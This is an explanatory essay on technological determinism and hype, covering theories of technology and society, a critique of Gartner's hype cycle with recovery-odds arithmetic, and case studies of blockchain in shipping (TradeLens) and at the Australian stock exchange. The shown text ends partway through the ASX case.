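# Technological determinism and the hype around blockchain, NFTs, virtual reality and AI

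## What technological determinism claims, and how hype works

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, that it shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. Few scholars call themselves technological determinists. *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong*, an essay on the term, describes it as one of many academic insults, a condition that critics diagnose in people who do not know they have it. The view is common outside universities. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper about information retrieval (the branch of computing behind search engines), describes it as dominant in computing today, where many people assume that AI will shape the future.

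When people apply technological determinism to a particular technology, they claim that it is coming, or will come into wide use, whatever people decide. Promoters have made such inevitability claims about blockchain, NFTs, virtual reality and AI. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep, so that no single party controls it or can quietly alter it. NFTs (non-fungible tokens) are unique blockchain entries that usually point to a digital item such as an image. Inevitability claims usually come with hype, meaning promises about a technology's future that go beyond the evidence and attract money, attention or political support.

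Hype and determinism are different. A historian can believe that steam power was inevitable without promoting anything, and a company can oversell a gadget without claiming that it is bound to succeed. But claiming that a technology is inevitable is a very effective way to promote it, because an investor who accepts the claim has little left to decide except when to buy.

### Two theses under one name

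In *Marx and the Machine*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1984) separated two theses that the word "determinism" combines. The first is that machines make history, meaning that technical change causes social change and matters more than any other cause. The second is that technical change is autonomous, meaning that it has no social causes. A full determinist needs both. If wages, wars and patent law determine which machines appear, the machines may still have powerful effects, but those effects originate in social causes.

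Many people hold one thesis without the other. Someone who thinks that the car remade the American city, but that it succeeded because of public road-building, accepts that machines make history and denies that they develop autonomously. Others accept autonomy but deny that machines make history, because they think that inventions come in a fixed order and that each society chooses what to do with them.

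Determinist claims also vary in strength. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) reports the usual distinction between hard determinists, who see technology as a necessary or sufficient condition of social change, and soft determinists, who see it as a key factor that may contribute to change. The paper places technological determinism and its opposite, social determinism, on a single continuum. Soft determinism is easy to defend, mostly because it excludes so little. Hardly anyone believes that the printing press made no difference. The practical conclusion that people can only adapt to technology requires a claim much closer to hard determinism.

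### From the hand-mill to the computer

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to a remark by Karl Marx. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. Shaw, in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, quotes the preceding sentences, in which Marx reasons that when people acquire new productive forces, they change how they earn their living and therefore all their social relations.

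MacKenzie thinks Marx's remark poorly represents his views. Marx counted human labour and skill among the productive forces, so he saw people as among the causes of change, and his long discussion of machinery in *Capital* describes the social relations of production shaping the machines. The remark is also doubtful as history. The medievalist Marc Bloch's work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because a central watermill made it easier to collect dues.

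Around 1900, American writers gave machinery a more independent role. Historians often trace technological determinism to the economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued that working with machines trained people to think in terms of impersonal cause and effect and wore away older habits of mind. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration" and expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

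The sociologist William Ogburn supplied a longer-lasting idea in 1922, when he gave the name "cultural lag" to the delay between an invention and the adjustment of law and custom to it. One of his examples was industrial injury: factory machinery maimed workers for decades before American states, from about 1910, passed general laws to compensate them. The example is fair, but the word "lag" implies that technology sets the right pace and that people who object to it are behind.

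The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) framed the debate for historians in *Do Machines Make History?*, which asked whether technology evolves in a fixed sequence and how a given technology imposes social relations on the people who use it. He believed that it does follow a sequence, because inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time and advances come in small steps. Nobody, for example, was experimenting with electricity in 1500. He also thought scientists could predict in general terms what technology would be capable of 25 or even 50 years ahead. He attributed these patterns to the limits of what people in a given age know and can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder, and ingenuity alone could not have produced steam engines in quantity before a metal-working industry existed.

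That evidence does not fully support Heilbroner's conclusion that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". Simultaneous discovery suggests that certain things become possible at a certain time, but not that people build everything possible. A historian who starts from the machines that exist will always find a path leading up to them. Heilbroner himself warned that arguments about technical sequences easily mistake "after" for "because of", and he claimed only a plausible case that deserved research.

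He was even more careful about social effects. The steam-mill needed semi-skilled operatives who came to the factory at fixed hours, while the hand-mill had needed craftsmen who could work at home, and each required its own kind of supervision. Yet the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as capitalist countries. Engineers liked to credit the typewriter with bringing women into offices, but Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. He therefore argued for a "soft determinism", a phrase borrowed from William James. A society with computers might be run by capitalists or commissars, but it would surely have technicians and bureaucrats. He also confined the problem to a particular period, when societies have unleashed technical change but have only rudimentary means of controlling it, so technology feels like an outside force. On that account, better public control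 could end the condition that determinism describes.

Some later writers on AI were less cautious. Fisher and Severini cite the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 asserted that a technological singularity (a point past which superhuman machines make human affairs unrecognisable) was inevitable, and that the process leading to it was unpredictable but "not important". They call this strong transformationalism. The weak version, which they find in the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that such a change is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. Critics can dispute the weak version's estimate of probability, but it is harder to say what would count against the strong version, which treats the outcome as certain and the route to it as unknown.

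### Who uses determinism, and for what

Historians had refuted determinism many times by 2008, but it persisted. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of technology and society, examined why in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) and sorted the doctrine into four kinds.

Justificatory determinism is the kind people use to defend a decision. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, describes industry witnesses who called the development of AI unavoidable and concluded that Congress should not try to limit its spread. Descriptive determinism is the kind scholars identify in other people's accounts of history. MacKenzie, for example, identifies it in the work of the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin, who equated the productive forces with technology and argued that they determine the form of society.

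Methodological determinism is the working rule of starting an inquiry with the technology and seeing how much it explains. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this approach in scenarios about the future of AI and sees some merit in it, because writers who start from the technology notice hard limits, such as energy supply, that any future system will face. But they also tend to miss the institutions and people that could change what happens, which is a serious fault in a scenario meant to guide action.

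Normative determinism is a situation in which efficiency and technical standards have displaced political judgement, so that technology is in practice accountable to nobody. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* doesn't use Wyatt's term, but it describes something close to this in researchers who treat the market's choice of technologies as legitimate and beyond criticism, and who only try to moderate or delay the harm.

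A claim that a technology is inevitable is worded as a forecast, but people nearly always use it to justify a decision, such as investing, complying or choosing not to legislate. The motive for making the claim does not settle whether it is true, since people often justify decisions with true premises.

### Rival accounts

The best-known alternative to technological determinism is the social construction of technology, the view that the choices of social groups determine which designs succeed and what people use them for. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set it out in 1984, using the bicycle as their example. The leading design in the 1870s was the high-wheeler, whose rider sat above a huge front wheel. Athletic young men prized it as fast and daring, while many women and older men saw it as dangerous because it threw people over the handlebars. The same object meant different things to different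 groups, which Pinch and Bijker called interpretive flexibility, and each group pressed for different changes.

The air tyre had a similar history. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, which sporting riders did not consider a problem, and they laughed at it until it began to win races. Riders then saw it as a way to go faster, and the dispute ended. By the late 1890s, the low-wheeled "safety bicycle" had become the standard bicycle. A cyclist in 1880 could not have known that the design would develop this way, even though it looks inevitable in hindsight.

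A determinist can reasonably reply that the safety bicycle spread to countries with very different social groups, presumably because it works well with human legs and on ordinary roads. The history shows that people chose among bicycle designs, but it is much less clear that anyone could have chosen to have no bicycles at all.

In a 1980 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner accepted that people choose designs, but stressed that a design, once built, continues to constrain people who had no part in the choice. His famous example was a set of parkway bridges on Long Island that were too low for buses. He believed the planner Robert Moses had them built that way to keep poor and Black New Yorkers from the beaches. Later scholars have disputed this account, partly because parkway rules excluded buses anyway.

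Winner also argued that some technologies require a particular kind of authority, a bolder claim that does not depend on the example of the bridges. A state that owns atomic bombs, for instance, will want a rigid chain of command over them, however it is governed otherwise. On this view, people can be free to decide whether to build a technology, but many of its effects are fixed once they build it.

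Winner also complained that the constructivists' concepts worked well for reconstructing old choices but seemed "distinctly impotent" for matters then before the public. The historian G. Pascal Zachary revives this complaint in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). He thinks nothing fundamental has changed in the 25 years since.

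Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, reconciled much of this by arguing that technical systems become harder to change as they grow. While a system is young, its builders, customers and regulators can push it in many directions. As it grows, it acquires power stations, trained engineers, suppliers and households full of appliances, and the people involved have reasons to keep it as it is. Hughes called the result technological momentum. In the 1890s, for example, Tokyo's electric company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, while Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60. Either frequency would have worked, but Japan still uses both, so after the 2011 earthquake the western half of the country could send only a little power to the east, which was short of it.

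Momentum leads to a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, change is slow and expensive. Chlorofluorocarbons went into refrigerators from about 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous gases. Chemists warned that they threatened the ozone layer only in 1974, when whole industries depended on them. Governments still agreed to limit them in 1987, so acting late is harder but sometimes worthwhile. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct and keeping alternatives available.

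Héder (2021), in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, relates the effort put into regulating AI to the technology's potential for lock-in, which he defines as the ability of a limited set of actors to force later generations onto a certain path. The definition is unusual because it attributes lock-in to people, even though it may feel like a property of the technology.

### How a promise gathers money and belief

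Only existing technologies have momentum, but a technology that does not exist yet, and so has no factories or customers, can still attract billions in funding. The sociology of expectations seeks to explain this by studying how promises about the future direct money, staff and policy in the present. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the method as looking *at* the future instead of into it, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) gives an overview of the field.

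Hype starts with a promoter who has an idea but no product. With no results to show, the promoter promises a future, and the people whose help is needed (engineers, funders, perhaps a minister) sign up for that. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, an essay on how technologists talk, observes that venture capitalists and the US National Science Foundation both want to hear deterministic pitches. This preference puts an applicant who thinks a technology may help some people in some places at a disadvantage against one who is sure it will change everything.

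Funding then makes the promise look sounder. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises turn into requirements, and studies the worldwide race for high-definition television as a case. A laboratory that has accepted funds is expected to produce results, and a ministry that has funded a programme has to defend it. Outsiders see the budgets, hiring and conferences and conclude that the technology must be promising, though these are only evidence that other people believe in it.

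As hype builds, people who have stayed out get nervous. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes hype as the illusion that an opportunity is quickly disappearing, which makes waiting for evidence look reckless. Fisher and Severini find the same pressure in the belief that AI will transform society, because it gives people who hold it a reason to try to be first.

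Fear of a rival can drive a project even when the rival is not seriously competing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium bombs might soon be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized. The Manhattan Project grew out of that warning and aimed to build a bomb before Germany did. But Germany never mounted a sustained effort, as Zachary notes in Technology and Society.

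The Americans did get a bomb, though, and the episode helps show when a forecast can fulfil itself. A belief affects the outcome only through what the believers do. If together they control the outcome, the belief can be enough, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail all withdraw their money and it fails. More often they control only part of the outcome, and the rest depends on other people or on physical limits. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, is the usual success story. MIT Technology Review's *Great expectations* calls it by far the most successful example of keeping technical progress in line with past promises, with densities that doubled every 18 to 24 months for almost 40 years. Chipmakers, toolmakers and software firms all planned for the next doubling, which made it safer for the others to do the same. But the doubling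 also had to be physically possible in silicon, and customers had to keep buying the chips.

If either of those conditions fails, belief cannot make up for it. Brown and Michael describe promises that run into "recalcitrant materials" or "unimpressed publics". Their case is xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. Enthusiasm could attract research funding, but it could not stop an immune system from rejecting a pig's organ or remove the risk that the tissue would carry an animal disease into the patient. Surgeons first put a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in 2022, decades after the early promises, and the patient lived for two months.

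Brown and Michael warn that people tend to revise their memory of what they expected to fit what happened. People also tend to credit a successful device's qualities and forget the accidents and organisations it depended on. This explains some of the apparent success of claims that a technology is inevitable, because failed forecasts are forgotten and the rest look like foresight.

Some promises about technology are harder to disprove than others. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts narrow technologies such as insulin, which either work or do not, with vague ones whose promoters can change the name or the purpose after a disappointment. He coins the term deep hype for promises about transforming civilisation that are too far off for anyone to check now. His main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. The concept convincingly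 explains how such a promise keeps its funding, but it cannot help test the promise, because a correct forecast about a distant event looks just like deep hype until the event happens.

The first Hype Studies Conference met at the Open University of Catalonia, in Barcelona, in September 2025. In *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues present a programme for a field of that name. They argue that hype is more than exaggeration, because it determines which futures people consider possible and fundable, and often narrows the alternatives. The field studies critics as well as promoters, since a critic can spread hype by turning a sales pitch into a warning, which Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype". It also has to address the model that made the word popular, the consultancy Gartner's curve of peak, collapse and recovery. But if every promise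 that attracts funds counts as hype, the word no longer separates a bad forecast from a good one, so the definition still has to include a comparison with the evidence.

### Four questions about any technology

A claim that a technology is inevitable usually combines several questions that can have different answers: whether anyone can build it, whether people will use it widely, whether its form is open to choice, and whether its effects are fixed. Social construction mostly concerns the technology's form, and Winner's argument about the bomb mostly concerns its effects. The strongest modern case for inevitability rests on competition between states and between firms. It is mainly about whether people can refuse to build and use something that gives their rivals an advantage.

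The system of interchangeable parts, which lets a worker assemble a musket from any lock and any barrel, shows how much the answers can differ. According to Heilbroner, it appeared first in France and then independently in England, so it was clearly feasible. It took root in neither country, for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, mainly because the government backed it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions in its way. That history partly shaped its form, since the most important customer was an army that wanted muskets. As for effects, factories in Detroit and the Soviet Union later ran on the same principle, under governments with very different politics.

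Public arguments about AI often confuse whether the technology will arrive with whether people can change its effects. Zachary, in Technology and Society, treats the US senator Bernie Sanders as a determinist, based on an October 2025 video in which Sanders said that everybody agrees AI and robotics will transform the country. But Sanders went on to propose a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the rich, so that workers would share in the gains. He assumes that the technology will arrive, but thinks voters can still change its effects.

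## The Gartner hype cycle, and how often technologies follow it

When a heavily promoted technology disappoints, its promoters often reply that disappointment is a normal stage on the way to success. They usually point to Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations peak, collapse and then recover to a plateau as the technology comes into routine use. If most technologies followed the curve, a collapse in expectations would be little reason to doubt that a technology was bound to succeed.

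### The five stages

In 1995, Jackie Fenn, an analyst who had joined Gartner the year before, drew the curve for a one-off report. Colleagues and clients liked it, according to Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle*, and Gartner turned it into an annual chart of emerging technologies. The company now produces more than 100 charts a year for different industries and markets. Fenn later called the curve "really an observation", as quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022).

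She had adapted the graph from someone else. David Gerard, a system administrator and blockchain critic, traces it to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who noticed that publicity for an innovation peaks well before a company's IT department can use it. Fosdick wanted to help readers tell which technologies would succeed. He wrote that only "technologies with a future" would grow as all vendors promise, a qualification that Gartner's graph lacks.

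*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes five stages. At the technology trigger, a breakthrough or a press release attracts attention, usually before anyone has a usable product. Publicity then climbs to the peak of inflated expectations, while the first products are still expensive and awkward. Bluetooth headsets, for example, cost $200 in 2002, although the chip would probably eventually cost about $5. Early trials fail publicly, press coverage turns negative and the technology enters the trough of disillusionment, where many suppliers merge or go out of business. On the slope of enlightenment, companies learn what the technology is good for. When this stage begins, often far fewer than 5% of potential users have the technology. The plateau of productivity starts at around 30%, as mainstream adoption takes off. Linden and Fenn expected an ordinary technology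 to take five to eight years to go through all the stages, and a slow one as long as two decades.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. Early on they rely mainly on the amount of hype, because they have little other evidence, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. A technology can be at different points on the curve at the same time for different uses. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

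In 2003 the hype cycle's vertical axis showed "visibility" and its horizontal axis "maturity". Gartner relabelled the vertical axis "expectations" in 2009, partly because a technology in the trough can still be very visible through bad press, as CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* explains. Gartner now says, on the page for its *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), that the horizontal axis relates expectations to an innovation's proven value over time. Neither axis has units, so an outsider cannot measure a technology to check its position on the curve.

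### Why the drawing suggests recovery

Gartner draws the cycle as a single line with technologies as dots along it. The line has no branch for failure, so a dot in the trough can only move up. The word "trough" also implies a recovery, because it means a low point between two higher ones.

The shape comes from combining two curves, which Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe separately. The first is a bell-shaped curve of hype, *H*(*t*), which rises and falls back. The second is an S-shaped curve of maturity, *M*(*t*), which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The drawing is roughly their sum:

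*height of the line at time t* = *H*(*t*) + *M*(*t*)

Once the excitement has passed, *H*(*t*) is close to zero and the whole recovery comes from *M*(*t*). Drawing the curve this way therefore means assuming that the technology matures. If a technology never becomes useful, *M*(*t*) stays near zero, and the line rises, falls and stays down. The sum is also questionable, because excitement and technical performance are different quantities and Gartner provides no formula for adding them.

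In WHYY's *Believe the hype*, a Gartner analyst named LeHong treats recovery from the slump as a given, saying that "of course, there is a third phase" in which the technology climbs out. According to Gartner's written description of the stages, however, investment continues in the trough only if the surviving suppliers improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters. Promoters tend to omit this condition. Gerard finds that Bitcoin and blockchain advocates often use the graph to present a collapse as a seasonal dip.

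Some technologies recover, and The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) gives two examples. Investors in 19th-century Britain poured money into railway shares, and after the crash the companies used the capital they had raised to build the track. The crash of 2000 brought down 135 big dotcom companies, but telecoms firms had already spent billions on fibre-optic cables, which today's internet uses. Both booms paid for durable infrastructure that people wanted to use afterwards, whereas a boom that mostly pays for advertising and speculation leaves much less for a recovery to build on.

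### What happened to the technologies on the charts

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, studied Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They tested the results for three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it) against counts of news articles and online searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach", and urged Gartner to base its placements on a mathematical model. Three technologies are too few to show how often technologies recover, but news and search counts do not depend on Gartner's analysts, who already have the curve in mind when they place a technology on it.

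In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found results that did not match the company's reports. They kept the idea that expectations can peak, collapse and recover, but proposed looking for these patterns within other models of how technologies develop. That would let a researcher record a peak without predicting a recovery.

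The investor Michael Mullany could find no review of how Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies had held up, so he wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well". Mullany came to believe that the median technology does not follow the cycle, and that people think otherwise because of the kind of selective memory that Brown and Michael describe.

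Many technologies disappeared from the charts. CIO Wiki counts more than 250 technologies over two decades, of which about 65 appeared only once, including "truth verification" in 2004 and "social TV" in 2011. Mesh networking, in which devices pass data to one another without a central hub, appeared in 2003 and in nine of the next eleven years without getting past the trough. Other technologies stayed just as far off. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) reproduces a passage in which Mullany notes that quantum computing was more than a decade away in 2000 and probably still was when he wrote. Successful technologies could also skip the early stages. Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on the slope in 2006 without having appeared at the peak.

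The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024, using Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of innovation, excitement, despondency and widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not recover. Other technologies, such as solar power and social media, became widely used without a boom and bust.

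These are the best figures available, but they are rough. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that the data were "vibe-based" and hard to draw definite conclusions from. For example, The Economist says cloud computing rose in a nearly straight line with no euphoria and no bust, while CIO Wiki lists it among the few technologies that roughly followed the curve. When WHYY interviewed LeHong, Gartner thought cloud computing was suffering from negative hype. If careful observers cannot agree on whether such a prominent technology had a slump, a count of slumps across hundreds of obscure ones must have a wide margin of error.

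Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, cites a 2020 analysis of 151 technologies as having demonstrated that most of them pass through all five stages before achieving widespread acceptance. That would contradict the evidence above, but the abstract of the analysis, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020), doesn't report what share of technologies completed the cycle. It describes a ranking of technologies from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017, using six indices such as a "technology power index" and a "weak signal analysis".

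Their top ten also makes Truong's reading hard to accept. Human augmentation came second and quantum computing third, though Mullany had named both as technologies whose expected arrival keeps being pushed back. A high rank evidently did not require widespread adoption. The apparent disagreement is therefore mostly about what the 2020 study measured, and it gives little reason to raise The Economist's estimate. Truong also acknowledges that few studies have systematically validated the model with real-time data.

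Studies that rely on Gartner's charts share a sampling problem, because Gartner chooses what goes on them. Its emerging-technologies chart for 2017 drew on more than 2,000 technologies (Gartner, 2017), and the equivalent chart for 2025 covered 29 (Gartner, 2025). Analysts looking for technologies that will interest clients are likely to pick ones people are already talking about and miss some that spread quietly. The completion rate among charted technologies may therefore differ from the rate among all new technologies by an unknown amount.

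Disappearing from a chart is also ambiguous. Gartner might drop a technology because it failed, because it became too ordinary to mention or because its name changed. The work that Gartner called data mining in the 1990s later went by "analytics" and then "big data". Someone who tracks only the names would count several dropouts where the underlying activity was one success.

### The odds of leaving the trough

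The Economist's two estimates together imply a third. If six in ten technologies in the trough stay down, four in ten recover. Let *T* be the share of all the technologies that enter the trough. Those that complete the cycle are the ones that enter the trough and then recover, so:

*T* × 0.4 = 0.2, which gives *T* = 0.5

Out of 100 technologies, about 50 enter the trough of disillusionment, and 20 of those recover while 30 do not. The other 50 never enter it. Some succeed without a slump, and others fade before they attract much excitement.

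The calculation assumes that both estimates cover the same technologies and that a technology which "rises again" is later widely adopted. It also relies on rounded figures. If 15% to 25% of technologies complete the cycle, and 35% to 45% of those that enter the trough recover, the share entering the trough could be anywhere from a third to about 70%.

A technology that has not recovered yet may still do so. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed video on demand as a "ghost", their word for a technology that basically works but too few people want. Video streaming has since become a common way to watch television. The six in ten therefore include some technologies that are just late, although this difference may not matter to an investor who needs a return within ten years.

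On these figures, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering if nothing else is known about it. The argument "we are in the trough, so recovery is coming" is therefore wrong more often than it is right, but critics who treat a slump as proof of failure are also overconfident. It is unclear whether entering the trough is a bad sign, because The Economist did not estimate how many of the 50 technologies that avoid it become widely used. If more than 20 do, a technology in the trough has worse prospects than one that never had a slump.

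Gartner replies that it never promised every technology would recover. In its current explanation of the cycle, it says that "some fall off along the way". In 2003 Linden and Fenn already had a category for "extinct" technologies, such as analogue high-definition television, which lost to digital. They also allowed for fast technologies that bypass the peak and the trough, and for "phoenix" technologies, including AI, that go through the cycle repeatedly. This is a fair defence of Gartner's honesty, but with so many exceptions, it is hard to think of a history that would count against the model. By accepting that some technologies never recover, Gartner also concedes that a position in the trough does not show whether a technology will recover.

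Much of Gartner's practical advice still applies even if a disappointing technology is unlikely to recover. Linden and Fenn told companies not to adopt a technology just because it was fashionable or ignore one just because it had disappointed people, and recommended other tools for choosing between technologies.

Anyone who wants a better estimate than 40% needs evidence about the particular technology. Fosdick suggested looking for users who can say from experience that "it works, because it worked for us". If, for illustration, such users were three times as common among technologies that later recover as among those that do not, finding them would raise the chance of recovery from 40% to about 67%. A new round of funding is weaker evidence, because shares are cheap in the trough and investors who believe in the curve may buy them whether or not anyone is using the technology.

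## Blockchain in shipping, on a stock exchange and as a national currency

Between 2016 and 2022, a shipping line, a stock exchange and a government each tried to run a large system on a blockchain. All three had money and some power to get others to take part. The results of these trials are better evidence about blockchain than the average odds of a technology recovering from a slump.

### What a blockchain adds to a database

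An ordinary database has an operator, such as a bank, who can add, correct or delete records, and everyone else has to trust the operator. A blockchain puts copies of the records on many computers, which follow shared rules for agreeing on each new batch of entries, or block. Each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to redo all the later blocks and get the other computers to accept the result. This is useful to people who need a common record and do not trust anyone to keep it, but many computers have to repeat and agree on work that one could do alone. Bitcoin, the first blockchain, handles about seven transactions a second, while card networks handle thousands.

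Bitcoin's computers also compete to solve puzzles for the right to add the next block and collect a reward. This process, called mining, uses a great deal of electricity. Winecoff and Lenhard (2023) point out in *Techno-Utopians, Scammers, and Bullshitters* that mining has become too expensive for most individuals, so miners have joined pools, and a few pools now do most of the mining. Private blockchains avoid mining by admitting only approved members, but the members must then trust whoever approves them. Neither kind of blockchain can check whether an entry is true, so if a clerk records a container of shoes as bananas, every copy of the ledger will contain the error.

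Promoters expected the benefits to reach far beyond money. In a TED talk in June 2016, the business writer Don Tapscott said that blockchain was the technology likely to have "the greatest impact on the next few decades", ahead of robotics and even AI. Ginni Rometty, then chief executive of IBM, said in 2017 that "what the internet did for communications, blockchain will do for trusted transactions". In 2015 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 800 technology executives and experts, 58% of whom expected a tenth of global GDP to be stored on blockchains by 2025.

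The target date of that last forecast has arrived. Crypto-assets were worth a total of a little over $4 trillion at their peak in October 2025, less than 4% of the world's annual output of about $117 trillion. Even this comparison is generous, because most of the $4 trillion consisted of tokens that people held in the hope that the price would rise. It was also never clear what "storing" GDP meant, since GDP measures a year's output and the value of tokens is a stock of wealth.

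In *Those Hyping Blockchain Need to Learn Internet History*, Sherman (2023) compares these promises to the technological determinism of early internet advocates. John Perry Barlow, for example, told governments in 1996 that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Barlow inferred that power would be decentralised because the network was, and Sherman thinks blockchain's promoters made the same mistake. The comparison is slightly too favourable to blockchain, because people adopted the internet almost everywhere, even though Barlow was wrong about its effects.

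### TradeLens

Shipping seemed a promising early use for blockchain. A container on its way from a farm to a shop passes through exporters, hauliers, ports, customs officers and at least one shipping line, each with its own records, often on paper. In 2014 the Danish shipping company Maersk followed a consignment of refrigerated goods from East Africa to Europe and counted about 30 people and organisations and more than 200 exchanges between them. No single party could see the whole journey, and few had reason to trust one another's records.

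Maersk and IBM announced a joint platform in January 2018 and later named it TradeLens. According to ABI Research, it ran on Hyperledger Fabric, software for private blockchains. Ports, carriers and customs authorities submitted documents and reported events, such as a container being loaded or clearing customs, which the parties to the shipment could then see. The larger carriers could run their own nodes, the computers that hold copies of the ledger, and so confirm that nobody, including Maersk, had altered a document.

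Maersk's rivals worried less about tampering than about helping to build a competitor's business, which they might one day depend on. Rolf Habben Jansen, chief executive of the German carrier Hapag-Lloyd, said in 2018 that the technology could be good but that an industry platform controlled by two companies was a contradiction in terms. Marvin Erdly, who ran TradeLens at IBM, acknowledged the difficulty that October, telling the news site CoinDesk, "Without that network, we don't have a product."

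Four rival carriers, MSC, CMA CGM, Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express, then joined in the middle of 2019, which gave TradeLens five of the six largest carriers and more than half of the world's container cargo. The sixth, COSCO of China, backed a competing blockchain network, which Hapag-Lloyd also joined. Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express did not fully connect their systems to TradeLens until June 2021, about two years after joining, when IBM (2021) still described the platform as "open and neutral".

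In November 2022 the partners announced they would close TradeLens. Maersk (2022) said that they had "successfully developed a viable platform" but had not achieved full global industry collaboration, so TradeLens could not meet its financial targets. Maersk had an interest in saying that the product worked, but PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens*, an analysis from the Port of Barcelona, also credits the platform with showing that blockchain could solve several problems in tracing cargo.

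If that is right, the problem was who owned the platform, which a shared ledger cannot fix. Even if a ledger stops Maersk from changing a rival's documents, Maersk can still own the business, set its prices and decide to close it. A platform with an ordinary database and a neutral owner might have done better. Carriers have since turned to common standards to digitise their paperwork. In February 2023 nine large shipping lines, including Maersk, committed to replacing paper bills of lading (the documents that give title to a cargo) with electronic ones by 2030, which they can do with or without a blockchain.

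A claim that TradeLens was inevitable could also have been self-fulfilling. A shipper gains little from a tracking platform that covers half its containers compared with one that covers them all. If every carrier had been convinced that TradeLens would become the industry standard, each would have had good reason to connect quickly, and it probably would have become the standard. But carriers that doubted the others would commit, or that hoped for a platform with a different owner, were better off signing up at little expense and waiting.

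### The Australian stock exchange

The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) did not need its competitors' consent to adopt the technology, because it already ran CHESS, the system that records who owns Australian shares and exchanges payment for ownership about two days after a trade. In January 2016 ASX selected an American company, Digital Asset, to design a possible replacement for CHESS, which dates from about 1994. The new system would use distributed ledger technology, the broader category that includes blockchain. ASX confirmed in December 2017 that it would go ahead, and brokers and software suppliers had little choice but to prepare for the change.

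ASX first planned to switch over in April 2021. In March 2020 it announced a delay, citing, among other reasons, the pandemic and its own lack of readiness, and that October it set a new date of April 2023. After record activity in March 2020, the exchange now wanted a system that could handle far more trades, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*.

By the end of 2021 the project was in serious trouble. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)* (2026) records that in early December Digital Asset proposed to deliver a fully working application in November 2022, which would have left about five months to test a system that the whole Australian market depends on. ASX rejected the plan. On 21 December the steering group rated the project "red", the worst of three grades. The boards discussed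 the red rating on 9 February 2022, and the next day ASX told the market the project was "progressing well". Less than seven weeks later it said a delay was very likely.

In August 2022 ASX delayed the launch again, to late 2024, and brought in the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) traced the technical problems largely to the distributed design. Each transaction had to travel from a user's node to the ledger and back out to all the nodes concerned. This delay was tolerable for most transactions, because the system could process many at once. But when several transactions changed the same record, such as one account's holding in one company, the system had to process them one at a time.

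Suppose, for illustration, that a round trip takes half a second. Changes to different holdings can be processed at the same time, but 10,000 changes to the same holding, made one after another, would take 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Grouping them into batches of 100 would cut that to 50 seconds. ASX's designers did use batches, but the ledger software limited their size, and Accenture found that some processes still had to run in sequence.

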